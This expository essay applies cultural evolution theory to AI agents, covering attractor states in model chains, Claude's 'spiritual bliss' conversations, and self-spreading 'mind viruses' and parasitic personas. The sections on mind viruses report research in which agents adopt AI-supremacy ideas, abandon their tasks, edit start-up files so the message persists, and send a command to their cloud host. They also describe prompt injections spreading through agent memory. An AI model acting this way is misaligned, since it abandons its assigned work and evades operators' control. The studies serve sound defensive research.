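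Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, object that Henrich and Boyd treated attraction as deterministic. In the moon model, nobody who hears that the moon is a rock concludes that it is conscious. If attraction is instead probabilistic, some learners will switch from one belief to the other in every round, and both attraction and selection will affect what the population ends up believing.

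### A model with both forces

Let A be the rule "Never share medical records except with the patient's doctor", and let B be the same rule without the exception. Suppose an agent that retells A drops the exception with probability 0.10, and an agent that retells B adds it with probability 0.02. Without selection, A's share settles where losses equal gains, at 0.02/(0.10 + 0.02), or about 17 per cent.

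Now suppose that agents also choose which messages to retell, and choose A w times as often as B. If A's share is p, its share among the chosen messages is

p* = wp/(1 + (w − 1)p)

and after the retelling it is

p' = 0.90p* + 0.02(1 − p*)

| How much more often agents choose A | Share at which A settles |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 17% |
| 5% more often | 23% |
| 20% more often | 50% |
| 50% more often | 72% |

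No advantage, however large, can take A above 90 per cent, because one retelling in ten still drops the exception.

The result depends on how often agents switch between forms as well as on which switch is more common. If both switches were a hundred times rarer, A would still settle at 17 per cent without selection, but an advantage of 5 per cent would take it to 98 per cent. Henrich and Boyd's conclusion is the extreme case in which agents never switch. The two sides therefore disagree less about logic than about how often learners change a trait compared with how strongly they prefer to copy it, a quantity that researchers can measure.

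Part of the disagreement is also about whether to count whole articles or their details. If an agent retells a news article and keeps the name of the city but drops the dates, we can equally well say that the article was transformed towards an attractor or that selection favoured one detail over another. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish three nested kinds of model. Evolutionary models track how common each type is over time, selectional models add that some types leave more descendants than others, and replicative models add that the descendants are copies. They place cultural attraction in the first and widest group and say that it amounts to selection only in certain circumstances. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, treat transmission as partly preserving and partly constructing what is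 passed on.

AI agents vary the mixture more than people do, since they can either forward a file unchanged or summarise it.

### Chains of Bayesian learners

In 2007 the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish explained where the probabilities of switching come from for one idealised kind of learner. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probability she gives to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. She combines it with the evidence to get a posterior, the probability she gives to each hypothesis afterwards. Griffiths and Kalish considered chains in which each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to her posterior, produces examples from it, and passes them to the next learner. They proved that such a chain converges on the prior, which means that after enough steps, learners pick each hypothesis with its prior probability.

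The core of the proof is short. Let P(h) be the prior and P(d|h) the probability that hypothesis h produces data d. Suppose the chain has already reached the prior, so that a learner holds h with probability P(h). The next learner then sees data d with probability P(d) = Σₕ P(d|h)P(h), and adopts h' with probability

Σ_d P(h'|d)P(d) = P(h')

So the prior reproduces itself. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the chain reaches this distribution from any starting point.

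Suppose learners give A a prior of 20 per cent, and a single example points to the right hypothesis 90 per cent of the time. A learner who hears from a believer in A then adopts B with probability 0.37, and one who hears from a believer in B adopts A with probability 0.09. A's share settles at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.37), which is 20 per cent. With three examples per learner, the probabilities fall to 0.11 and 0.03, but A's share still settles at 20 per cent. More evidence makes beliefs change more slowly along the chain, so even weak selection has more influence.

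If learners always adopt the more probable hypothesis instead of choosing at random, A settles at 50 per cent in the example with a single piece of evidence. With a prior of 5 per cent, they would abandon A at once and never return. A chain of such learners shows the direction of a bias but not its strength.

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Griffiths used the theorem to measure language models' priors. They had GPT-4 make a prediction from some data, used that prediction to generate new data, and repeated this until the starting point no longer mattered. The resulting priors, including those for everyday quantities, broadly resembled human ones. One could in principle use the same method to find which rules a model drifts towards when it learns norms from other agents. The inference depends on the model behaving like a Bayesian learner that samples from its posterior, which is an approximation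 at best.

### The telephone game in full

Perez and colleagues avoid that assumption. They look for the point at which a text stops changing, whether or not the model has a prior in the human sense. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts, which were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. At each of 50 steps, another copy of the model received the latest version and the chain's instruction, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write something new, or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction, or 1,800 in all.

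The researchers used software to measure four properties of the texts. Toxicity is the estimated probability that a text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive. Difficulty is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters. None of these properties is a value, though toxicity comes closest to a disposition that developers deliberately train.

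For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final text from the initial one:

final = I + s × initial

If each new chain started where the previous one ended, the same line would apply each time until the value stopped changing. That final value, I/(1 − s), is the attractor's position, and the attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose texts of 500 and 2,000 characters end up at 800 and 1,100. Then s is 0.2, I is 700, the position is 875 characters and the strength is 0.8. A strength of 0 would mean that differences between the starting texts survived completely, and a strength of 1 that they disappeared.

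Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The pattern held in an additional experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama model showed weaker attraction than GPT-3.5, Mixtral and the smaller Llama. Texts became more positive under the two freer instructions than under rephrasing.

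The researchers varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, with the smaller Llama model. Higher temperature strengthened attraction when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued the text. The researchers suggest that higher temperature makes the output less constrained by the original wording, which constrains it little anyway when the model is told to continue. This fits the two-force model, in which more frequent switching brings a population to its attractor faster.

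The measure can indicate strong attraction where there is none. If a chain's texts stopped depending on the starting text and then varied at random, the slope would be 0 and the strength 1, although nothing attracted the chain to any particular point. The measure also relies on a straight line, which can describe only one attractor. With both Llama models, the texts' positivity gathered around two separate values, and a single fitted position could fall between them, where few texts end up. Henrich and Boyd's argument requires two attractors, so the Llama chains would be the natural ones in which to add selection.

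Perez and colleagues did not include selection in their experiment. Each text had exactly one successor, so no text could leave more descendants than another. The experiment therefore tests attraction alone, and it cannot show whether attraction or selection would prevail where agents choose what to pass on.

### Conversations that drift

Two copies of a model in conversation also form a chain, except that each copy reads the whole conversation so far, not just the latest message. The best-known case is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of the model and gave them no task. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and most conversations ended with themes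 such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had not intentionally trained the model for it.

Having a task did not always prevent the drift. In automated tests where the model had a specific role, sometimes a harmful one, it reached the same state within 50 turns about 13 per cent of the time. In one test, it began by planning a hidden criminal network and ended by producing Buddhist phrases. When the copies could end a conversation themselves, they usually did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not gone further.

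The blogger Scott Alexander explains the drift in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* as a small bias that accumulates. In his view, training Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious gave it the character of a mild hippie. He compares the drift to hippies living together, who would talk about little besides consciousness even if each one alone mentioned it only occasionally. This explanation relies on attraction alone, since no messages were competing for readers. It also explains why users with ordinary questions would rarely notice the bias.

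The attractor changed when the model's weights changed. In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment with several generations of Claude for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, again running 200 conversations per model.

| Model | What stood out in its conversations with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness was the main topic in 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 32% ended in spiritual bliss |
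| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% ended in exchanges of single emoji |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% ended in exchanges of single emoji |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 55% ended in circular talk about being unable to end the conversation |

According to Anthropic, the bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, nevertheless found it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B also reached the state, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The two results may not conflict, because the studies used different opening instructions and different tests. Anthropic counted endings with celebratory emoji, infinity symbols and affirmations in capitals. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a broader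 test, asking a language model to judge whether a conversation had become meditative or symbolic.

An attractor shared by models from four developers probably comes partly from the human writing they all learned from. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes a related similarity among GPT, Claude and Gemini models. When researchers prompted the models to keep attending to their own processing, their descriptions of the resulting state were more alike across the three families than their descriptions of any comparison state. This is evidence about what models write, but it doesn't settle whether they experience anything.

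Conversations can also end in places other than spiritual themes. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker for and one against. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies moved towards a region characteristic of that model. Three repeats of selected debates ended in similar regions, and so did conversations in which neither speaker had a side to defend.

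When different models debated, they usually ended up closer together than their usual end points were, by 24 per cent on average. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 per cent of the way from its own usual end point towards its partner's, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27 per cent. These percentages are rough because random variation in a model's own end point inflates them. The style of the replies also changed. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more with it than with copies of themselves. Opinions followed no such pattern, so a shared style is poor evidence of a shared view. Some models softened their positions, GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, and Grok kept its strong position throughout.

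### Telling the two explanations apart

Both accounts predict that a population will converge, so observing convergence isn't enough to tell which is right. To test them, an experimenter would have to control how agents choose messages separately from how they pass them on. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because a program can pick messages at random or copy them word for word. The table gives the predictions for the rule about medical records, assuming agents choose the version with the exception 50 per cent more often.

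| | Agents rewrite each message | A program copies each message exactly |
|---|---|---|
| A program picks messages at random | 17% keep the exception | The share changes only by drift |
| Agents pick the messages | 72% keep the exception | 100% keep the exception |

Attraction explains the outcome if the upper left cell gives nearly the same result as the lower left, and selection explains it if the share of messages with the exception barely changes when a program picks the messages. The experimenter could also start some populations with the exception in every message and others with it in none. In this model, both groups end up at the same share whenever agents rewrite the messages, but not when a program both picks and copies them.

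Earlier experiments suggest that the answer depends on the setting. The equation that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to wording on the German wiki has the same form as the two-force model without selection, except that the agents' trained habits replace the switching probabilities. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* describes something closer to the opposite case. Small neural networks took turns naming an object in a scene for a partner. When the partner identified the right object, training made the speaker more likely to use that symbol again. Listeners also learned to imitate the speakers. The networks had seen no human language, so they could not have inherited a preference for any symbol from it. Even so, the more widely a population shared its conventions, the easier its language was to learn. Selection by success can therefore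 produce the kind of trait that learners reconstruct well.

For values, the missing measurement is how often an agent that receives one principle acts on another.

### Whether developers could engineer an attractor

If agents tend to restore a value whenever a message loses it, nobody has to protect every message. Lopez-Sola and colleagues favour this approach, which they call positive alignment. They want to prevent harm and also look for attractors that support human flourishing. Some evidence suggests that training can move attractors. In the two models that Perez and colleagues tested with and without fine-tuning, the fine-tuned versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts. Claude's end states also changed from one generation to the next, though Anthropic does not attribute this to a deliberate effort in its system card.

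Suppose developers make honesty an attractor, so that agents turn a deceptive rule into an honest one in 10 per cent of retellings and do the reverse in 2 per cent. In the two-force model, 17 per cent of rules would then be deceptive in the long run. If deception pays, so that agents copy deceptive rules 50 per cent more often, that share rises to 72 per cent. To hold it at 20 per cent, agents would have to correct 32 per cent of deceptive rules at each retelling, rather than 10. An engineered attractor could thus resist accidental decay and weak incentives, but developers relying on it would still have to remove strong rewards for the opposite behaviour.

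Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether the bliss state makes models safer. They placed finished conversations in a model's context, then asked it 300 questions that sought dangerous scientific information. Every model that did not already answer nearly all of them safely gave more safe answers than before, and the gain was larger after conversations that had reached the bliss state. But those conversations came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while the ones that had not reached it came mostly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so the difference may be due to which models produced the conversations. DeepSeek also became safer after a conversation about arithmetic. Grok refused about six times as many harmless requests as before, which does not suggest that its values improved.

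The conversations also led models to describe the world as safer and better, and to agree more often with moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a person's culture or standpoint. A developer might welcome the first change but not the second. Attractors may come as bundles of traits, so a developer who chose one for its effect on responses to dangerous questions would get the other traits too.

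Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, fine-tuning a model on its own behaviour after such a conversation, so that the effect no longer depends on the context. Even if this worked, it would only give the model a new starting disposition. To test whether the disposition had become an attractor, researchers would have to give copies of the model messages that contradict it, let them rewrite those messages over many steps, and then check what the last copies do when honesty or caution puts them at a disadvantage.

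## Self-propagating messages as replicators

A chain letter spreads because it tells its readers to send copies to their friends. Such messages can also pass between AI agents. They depend on copying, unlike an attractor, which can lead agents to the same idea even when they copy each other badly.

### Replicators and memes

A replicator is something that people, machines or natural processes copy, and whose own features affect how many copies they make. In the chapter *Memes* of his book *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that genes are not the only replicators. He gave the name "meme" to a unit of imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whom Dawkins quotes, compared a meme that takes hold in a brain to a virus that takes over a cell.

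Dawkins later defined a replicator more broadly, as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). Any page copied on a photocopier is a replicator in this sense. He called a replicator "active" if it influences its own chances of being copied. A chain letter is active, since people may copy it more often if it threatens bad luck.

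Dawkins argued that a successful replicator needs longevity, fecundity and fidelity. Longevity is how long copies last, and fecundity is how many more copies they produce. He thought that fecundity mattered much more than longevity, and that the lifespan of any single copy mattered little because "Auld Lang Syne" will outlive everyone who now remembers it.

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins admitted that he was on "shaky ground" about how faithfully memes are copied, because people usually change an idea as they pass it on. He had himself reworked the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers in the book. It was also unclear how many memes a symphony contains, even if a tune might be one. He counted any part that people can pick out and copy by itself, such as a phrase from Beethoven's Ninth Symphony that a radio station had adopted as its call sign.

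Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argued that two people's ideas may be very similar, and one may have caused the other, without the second being a copy of the first. For example, one person's yawn sets off another's, and the two look alike, but nobody learns how to yawn by watching. If people likewise rebuild ideas from hints, a stable tradition doesn't prove that they copy accurately. Memetics, the study of culture as memes, never overcame such objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers have largely abandoned it, though other evolutionary approaches to culture absorbed some of its insights.

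Text that agents copy word for word avoids much of this criticism. Its fidelity is practically 1. It also has a clear beginning and end, so a researcher can count the copies. No agent would write the same thousand words by chance, so a match that long indicates copying. But a copy does nothing until a model interprets it. If agents store a message and never act on it or forward it, the message has longevity and fidelity but no fecundity.

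### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces. The same number works for messages. If a carrier contacts c agents that don't yet have the message, and each of them becomes a carrier with probability p, then

R = cp

If each carrier contacts four others and 30 per cent of them adopt the message, each carrier produces an average of 1.2 new ones, so R is 1.2. A hundred carriers then produce 120 new ones, who produce 144, and the tenth generation has about 620. If only 2 per cent adopt the message, R is 0.08. A hundred carriers produce eight, those eight will probably produce one or none, and the message dies out. A message can keep spreading only if R is above 1, which takes more than 3.3 contacts per carrier at 30 per cent adoption and more than 50 at 2 per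 cent.

Even a message with R above 1 can die out by chance while it has few carriers. In the example with R = 1.2, the first carrier fails to convince any of its four contacts 24 per cent of the time. A message that starts with one carrier dies out about 60 per cent of the time when failures in later generations are included.

R also falls when some agents cannot adopt the message. If a share v of agents is immune, R becomes R(1 − v), which is below 1 once v exceeds 1 − 1/R. To stop a message, an operator has to protect more than one agent in six if R is 1.2, and more than two in three if R is 3.

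### When the software does the copying

In 2024, several teams of security researchers showed that harmful messages could spread through groups of agents. Some were jailbreaks, which get a model to break its developer's rules. Others were prompt injections, which a model mistakes for instructions from its user. The agents' software stored incoming text and images unchanged in memory and later put them back into an agent's context. As Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues point out in *Mind Viruses* (2026), the software did the copying, and nobody had to persuade the agent to adopt anything.

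Such copying can be very fast. In a simulation by Xiangming Gu and colleagues with up to a million agents, a single image in one agent's memory spread exponentially and reached almost all of them. If the number of carriers doubles in every round of conversation, it grows from one to about a million in 20 rounds.

Whether the growth stops depends on how quickly carriers lose the message. Suppose that, while the message is rare, each carrier passes it to β new agents on average each round and loses it with probability γ. A carrier then keeps the message for 1/γ rounds on average, so R is β/γ, and the message dies out if γ is larger than β. If β is 0.5, the message dies out when carriers keep it for less than two rounds on average. Gu and colleagues derived a condition of this kind for judging defences. An operator can meet it without changing the model, by clearing memories more often or by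 checking messages before the software stores them.

These experiments provide little evidence about values. The agents produced harmful output while the message was in their context, but the message would have spread just as well if they had rejected everything in it, as long as the software kept storing and forwarding it. Other researchers have found strings of text that make a model repeat them. These strings also spread well, but they are easy to notice because they stop the agent from doing any other work.

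### Ideas that agents choose to pass on

Papadopoulos and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, studied messages that agents spread by persuading one another. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to transmit it further. This is horizontal transmission of a trait that includes an urge to teach it. The researchers had another AI model write and repeatedly revise the messages, and kept the versions that spread best.

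Their first setting was a team of six agents working on a shared programming project. Each agent could run commands, edit files, send private messages and keep a memory file. One of the six started with the idea in its instructions and could do nothing except send messages. The idea was one of four:

- **Whale welfare**, which the researchers classed as benign
- **AI welfare**, or moral concern for AI systems, also benign
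- **The supremacy of one country**, which they classed as harmful and tested with China, the United States and Germany
- **AI supremacy**, or the dominance of AI systems over people, also harmful

After 30 turns, the software warned the other agents that it was about to erase their context and gave them a last chance to write in their memory files. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning the notes clearly argued for the idea. They had also tried judging whole conversations and questioning the agents afterwards, but found these measures too noisy.

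The score measures a stated value, but in some teams the agents' behaviour also changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that took up the cause of whales wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, but could not because they had no email. Gemini 3 Flash agents that adopted AI supremacy abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and added lines to start-up files so that the message would reappear. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted it. Gemini agents with harmful ideas also often discussed how to convert or exclude teammates that did not share them.

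### Harmful ideas and differences between models

Benign ideas generally spread in every model tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that more capable models may resist harmful ideas better, though these models differ in many other ways, including their safety training.

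A second set of messages told agents to take specific actions, ranging from creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting files from a user's home directory. All four messages spread among both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, even though no harmful ideology had spread among the Haiku agents. The messages presented the actions as useful or routine, so Haiku's resistance seems to have depended more on whether a request looked harmful than on whether it was. Still, the researchers tried several times to write a message that would make Haiku agents leak secrets and failed.

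GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku to these requests, so general ability was a poor predictor of susceptibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the researchers put a message directly into a Sonnet agent's own instructions, the agent deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its instructions were otherwise empty. All of these models now have successors, and the researchers had optimised the messages against Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so the comparison probably makes the other models look more resistant than they are.

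### Network shape and repeated transmission

In the main version of the programming experiment, the original carrier could write to every agent. In another version, it could write to only one agent, which could reach the rest. Adoption was much lower in that version because the intermediate agent usually did not pass the idea on. This suggests that much of the spread in the main version came from the original carrier's repeated messages. Its contacts adopted the idea but did not become good carriers themselves, and R counts only new carriers that can produce others.

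To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a second setting in which agents met in pairs, had ten turns each, and then lost their context and kept only their files. One of these, the soul file, held the agent's personality and goals, and the software loaded it into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. The researchers copied this design from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Agents that had picked up a message then met new agents, in chains of up to ten steps.

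The researchers scored separately whether an agent's files contained something it was likely to pass on and whether the agent still held the original ideology, which they tested with questions such as a request for advice on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents. Often the first score stayed high while the second collapsed, so the messages kept their fecundity but lost their fidelity, and what spread at the end was hardly the same trait. A message about the dominance of American technology ended up as a remark about depending on Linux, the operating system the agents were using. A message about AI rights still asked each agent to acknowledge the next one but no longer mentioned rights.

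This happened partly because agents retold the message in their own words, which moved it towards something they found more acceptable. The message also blended with the helpful character that the soul file already described. Messages that kept their content over many steps mostly included a request for exact copying. Selection had thus produced replicators in Dawkins's strict sense, and in longer runs there were some signs of further adaptation.

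Where an agent stored the message made a large difference. The table covers the requests for specific actions, and its last column assumes four meetings per carrier.

| Where the carrier kept the message | Share of carriers | Meetings that produced a new carrier | Failures due to the carrier | Failures due to the other agent | R with four meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soul file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% | 2.2 |
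| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% | 0.7 |

Agents that kept the message in an ordinary file often overlooked it in their next session, or read it and ignored it. With four meetings each, these carriers would not cause an outbreak, but carriers whose software loaded the message in every session would. The outbreak therefore depended on both persuasion and software, because an agent had to be willing to write the message down before the software could keep loading it.

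### Idle agents, busy agents and warnings

Agents with no task and an empty soul file were the easiest to convince. Having work to do protected agents mainly by distracting them, as carriers that found old project files often forgot to mention the message. Dawkins argued that memes compete above all for a brain's time, and messages evidently compete for an agent's turns in the same way. A strong personality did not make agents more resistant. One agent with a pirate persona accepted a message about installing software and promised, in pirate dialect, to pass it on.

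When the researchers told agents that they were on a social network, the agents trusted posts less and repeated them only in diluted form. As a result, no message spread by persuasion alone in a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A hybrid of a message and an ordinary computer virus spread moderately well among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but software was again doing the copying. The researchers also looked through real Moltbook posts and found several attempts to start a mind virus but no clear success.

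A short paragraph in the soul file warning the agent about self-spreading patterns of thought was by far the best protection. It gave nearly total immunity and held up when the researchers tried to develop new messages to defeat it, though they had limited time and used a fairly simple method. Warned agents often persuaded carriers to delete the message from their own soul files, so the resistance could spread too. By the earlier formula, a message with an R of 2.2 would die out if about 55 per cent of agents had such a warning, and fewer would be enough if they also cured others.

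### The viral persona

Whatever their subject, the messages tended to sound alike. They were full of references to resonance, echoes, "protocols" and "nodes", and they often described the agent as a conscious being trying to preserve its memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this the viral persona. The persona could have come from selection, if such language helps messages spread, or from the model that wrote them. To find out which, the researchers had the same model write new messages without any selection and compared these with the ones that had spread best.

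| Theme | New messages | Messages that had spread well |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Agents as nodes in a network | 86% | 79% |
| Imitation technical language | 36% | 45% |
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 29% | 22% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 50% | 14% |

Most themes were about equally common in both groups, so selection did not create them. The model already wrote this way when asked for an idea that spreads, and so did nearly every other model the researchers tried. Sperber's objection applies here too, since two agents that talk about resonance may each do so because of their weights rather than because one copied the other.

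The mystical language may still help messages spread a little. When the researchers removed it, harmful messages spread less well on average, though some still spread well. The researchers also found a direction in the internal activity of two open models that corresponded to its themes. Strengthening this direction made agents with a hobby or belief contact others much more often. This may be because models associate mystical language with spreading ideas, or because the themed texts used to find the direction contained stronger appeals to spread ideas.

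### Personas that people repost

Some AI-written texts have spread with human help. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand and found that, from about April 2025, ChatGPT users, mostly of GPT-4o, began to report that they had "awakened" a conscious persona. Many then posted the persona's manifestos about spirals, recursion and AI rights, and some eventually let it write nearly all their comments.

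These users also shared two kinds of text that could bring such personas back. "Seeds" were prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores" were records that let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. Some people posted manifestos, hoping developers would train future models on them. A text could thus pass from one model's output, through a person, into another model's context and perhaps eventually into its weights.

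The evidence for an epidemic is weak. Lopez gives examples but no count of cases, and searched for accounts that fitted the pattern. Many cases may also have had a common source. A contaminated well can make hundreds of people ill in the same week without any of them infecting each other, and a change to a widely used chatbot could have a similar effect. Lopez suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 set off the boom, and reports a decline after OpenAI temporarily withdrew the model in August. Some users were upset to find insights they had thought were private in other people's posts, which suggests that they had arrived at the same themes independently. But in the few full transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed. Estimating R would require knowing how many users had read a seed before their own persona appeared.

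Readers of the post also disputed the word "parasitic". One argued that people who believe they are helping a conscious being have an ordinary reason to post its words, and that calling them hosts is like calling Christianity a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a host may be happy to help its parasite, and that the word applies only where a persona does harm, mostly by reinforcing false beliefs. But predicting which texts will spread requires knowing why people choose to repost them.

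Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the pattern of text and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then sincerely wish its user well while belonging to a pattern that harms the user as it spreads. Douglas also predicts that how a pattern spreads will affect how much harm it does. A persona that depends on a long relationship needs a user who can keep functioning, while one that spreads through training data needs a user only until its text is online. If selection is strong, distinct variants suited to different routes should have appeared by late 2026, and Douglas accepts that it would count against the idea if personas remained uniform. The comparison with parasites may also fail because texts can mix freely and companies replace the models that host them every few months.

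### How serious the risk is

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. A message for a particular purpose takes effort to develop, and it may fail on another model or under different instructions. Attackers also usually have easier options. When a team of agents shares a computer, controlling one agent already gives access to the machine, and on a social network, posting the same message thousands of times is simpler than convincing others to repeat it. Harmful messages also have to get past the defences that developers build against jailbreaks in general, and adding a warning takes almost no effort.

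Several of these reasons could weaken. Companies may run many specialised agents, of which outsiders can contact only a few. A message passed between agents might then be the only way to reach one with valuable permissions. Agents may also find connections that nobody planned, as OpenAI's test agents did on the German wiki. Once a large share of a network carries a message, operators would have to reset most of the carriers at about the same time, or those they missed would spread it again. The researchers consider it crucial to learn whether agents' ability to persuade one another will grow faster than their resistance to persuasion. They also expect that some mind viruses could arise without a designer, for instance if text promoting an idea keeps returning to models through their training data.

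## How model weights and human culture change each other

Text that a model writes can reach later models through their training data, and people may read, repeat or rewrite it on the way. Over many rounds, models and human culture could therefore change each other. Cultural evolution theory describes a similar link between genes and culture, called dual inheritance. People inherit genes from their parents and culture from many others, and each affects selection on the other.

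### Milk, genes and weights

The standard example is dairying. Babies digest the sugar in milk with an enzyme called lactase, which most people stop producing in childhood. About a third of the world's adults still produce it, and most of them descend from peoples who kept dairy animals. Europeans used milk for thousands of years before the gene variant that keeps lactase active became common. People who could digest milk left more descendants, and different variants with the same effect spread in Europe, East Africa and Arabia. A cultural practice had changed which genes selection favoured, and those genes made the practice more worthwhile.

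The genetic side of this process is much slower than the cultural side, since a village can learn to milk goats in a season. If people with the variant have 3 per cent more children than people without it, and all those children inherit it, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 3 per cent per generation. At that rate, the variant takes about 155 generations, or roughly 4,000 years, to rise from 1 to 50 per cent.

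In the AI version of this idea, the slow system is a model's weights, which normally stay fixed between releases, and the fast one is the text that people and models produce every day. Weights and text form a loop only if people take up what models write and new models learn from the resulting text. Brinkmann and colleagues thought it inevitable that future machines would train on a mixture of human and machine content. The two kinds of content are already hard to tell apart, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues did not use the human answers they had collected.

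### What people take up from machines

Go offers an unusually detailed record of people learning from a machine. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, and found that their play improved suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. But professionals can still consult Go programs, so the record doesn't show whether human players would preserve the new skill without the programs.

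In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people preserve a machine's discovery after the machine is removed. They paid 1,155 people to move through networks of linked nodes, winning or losing points on each of ten moves. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people tend to avoid, to reach links worth 400 points each. A simple learning program could find this strategy in five minutes because it could practise on 1,000 networks in that time, while people managed six.

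The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines. Every later player was human and chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' average scores but not which of them were machines. In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, some people used the best strategy in every later generation. In the other six, it spread at first and then died out.

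Success bias made this possible. In the first generation of learners, 90 per cent chose a machine to learn from. When the researchers simulated a similar process in which learners picked their teachers at random, adding machines no longer helped the population adopt a strategy that was hard to discover. They conclude that a machine's discovery lasts among people if it is hard for them to find, easy enough for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not yet met the second condition, because scientists use its predictions without having learned to make them.

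The trait in this experiment was a strategy, and every player could see how well it performed. Honesty and loyalty have no comparable score, so people would have to judge a machine's values some other way before copying them for their merits.

People also copy machines when there is nothing to gain. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT overuses by having GPT models edit human writing and noting which words became more common. "Delve" was near the top of the list. They then searched for these words in 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation, because people talking freely can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. They have since extended the study to April 2026.

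Researchers estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than this estimate (95 per cent interval, 22 to 63 per cent). The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common (13 clearly) and eight became less common (two clearly).

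An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that talking to a chatbot can cause such changes. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other synonym 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The test came minutes after the game, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

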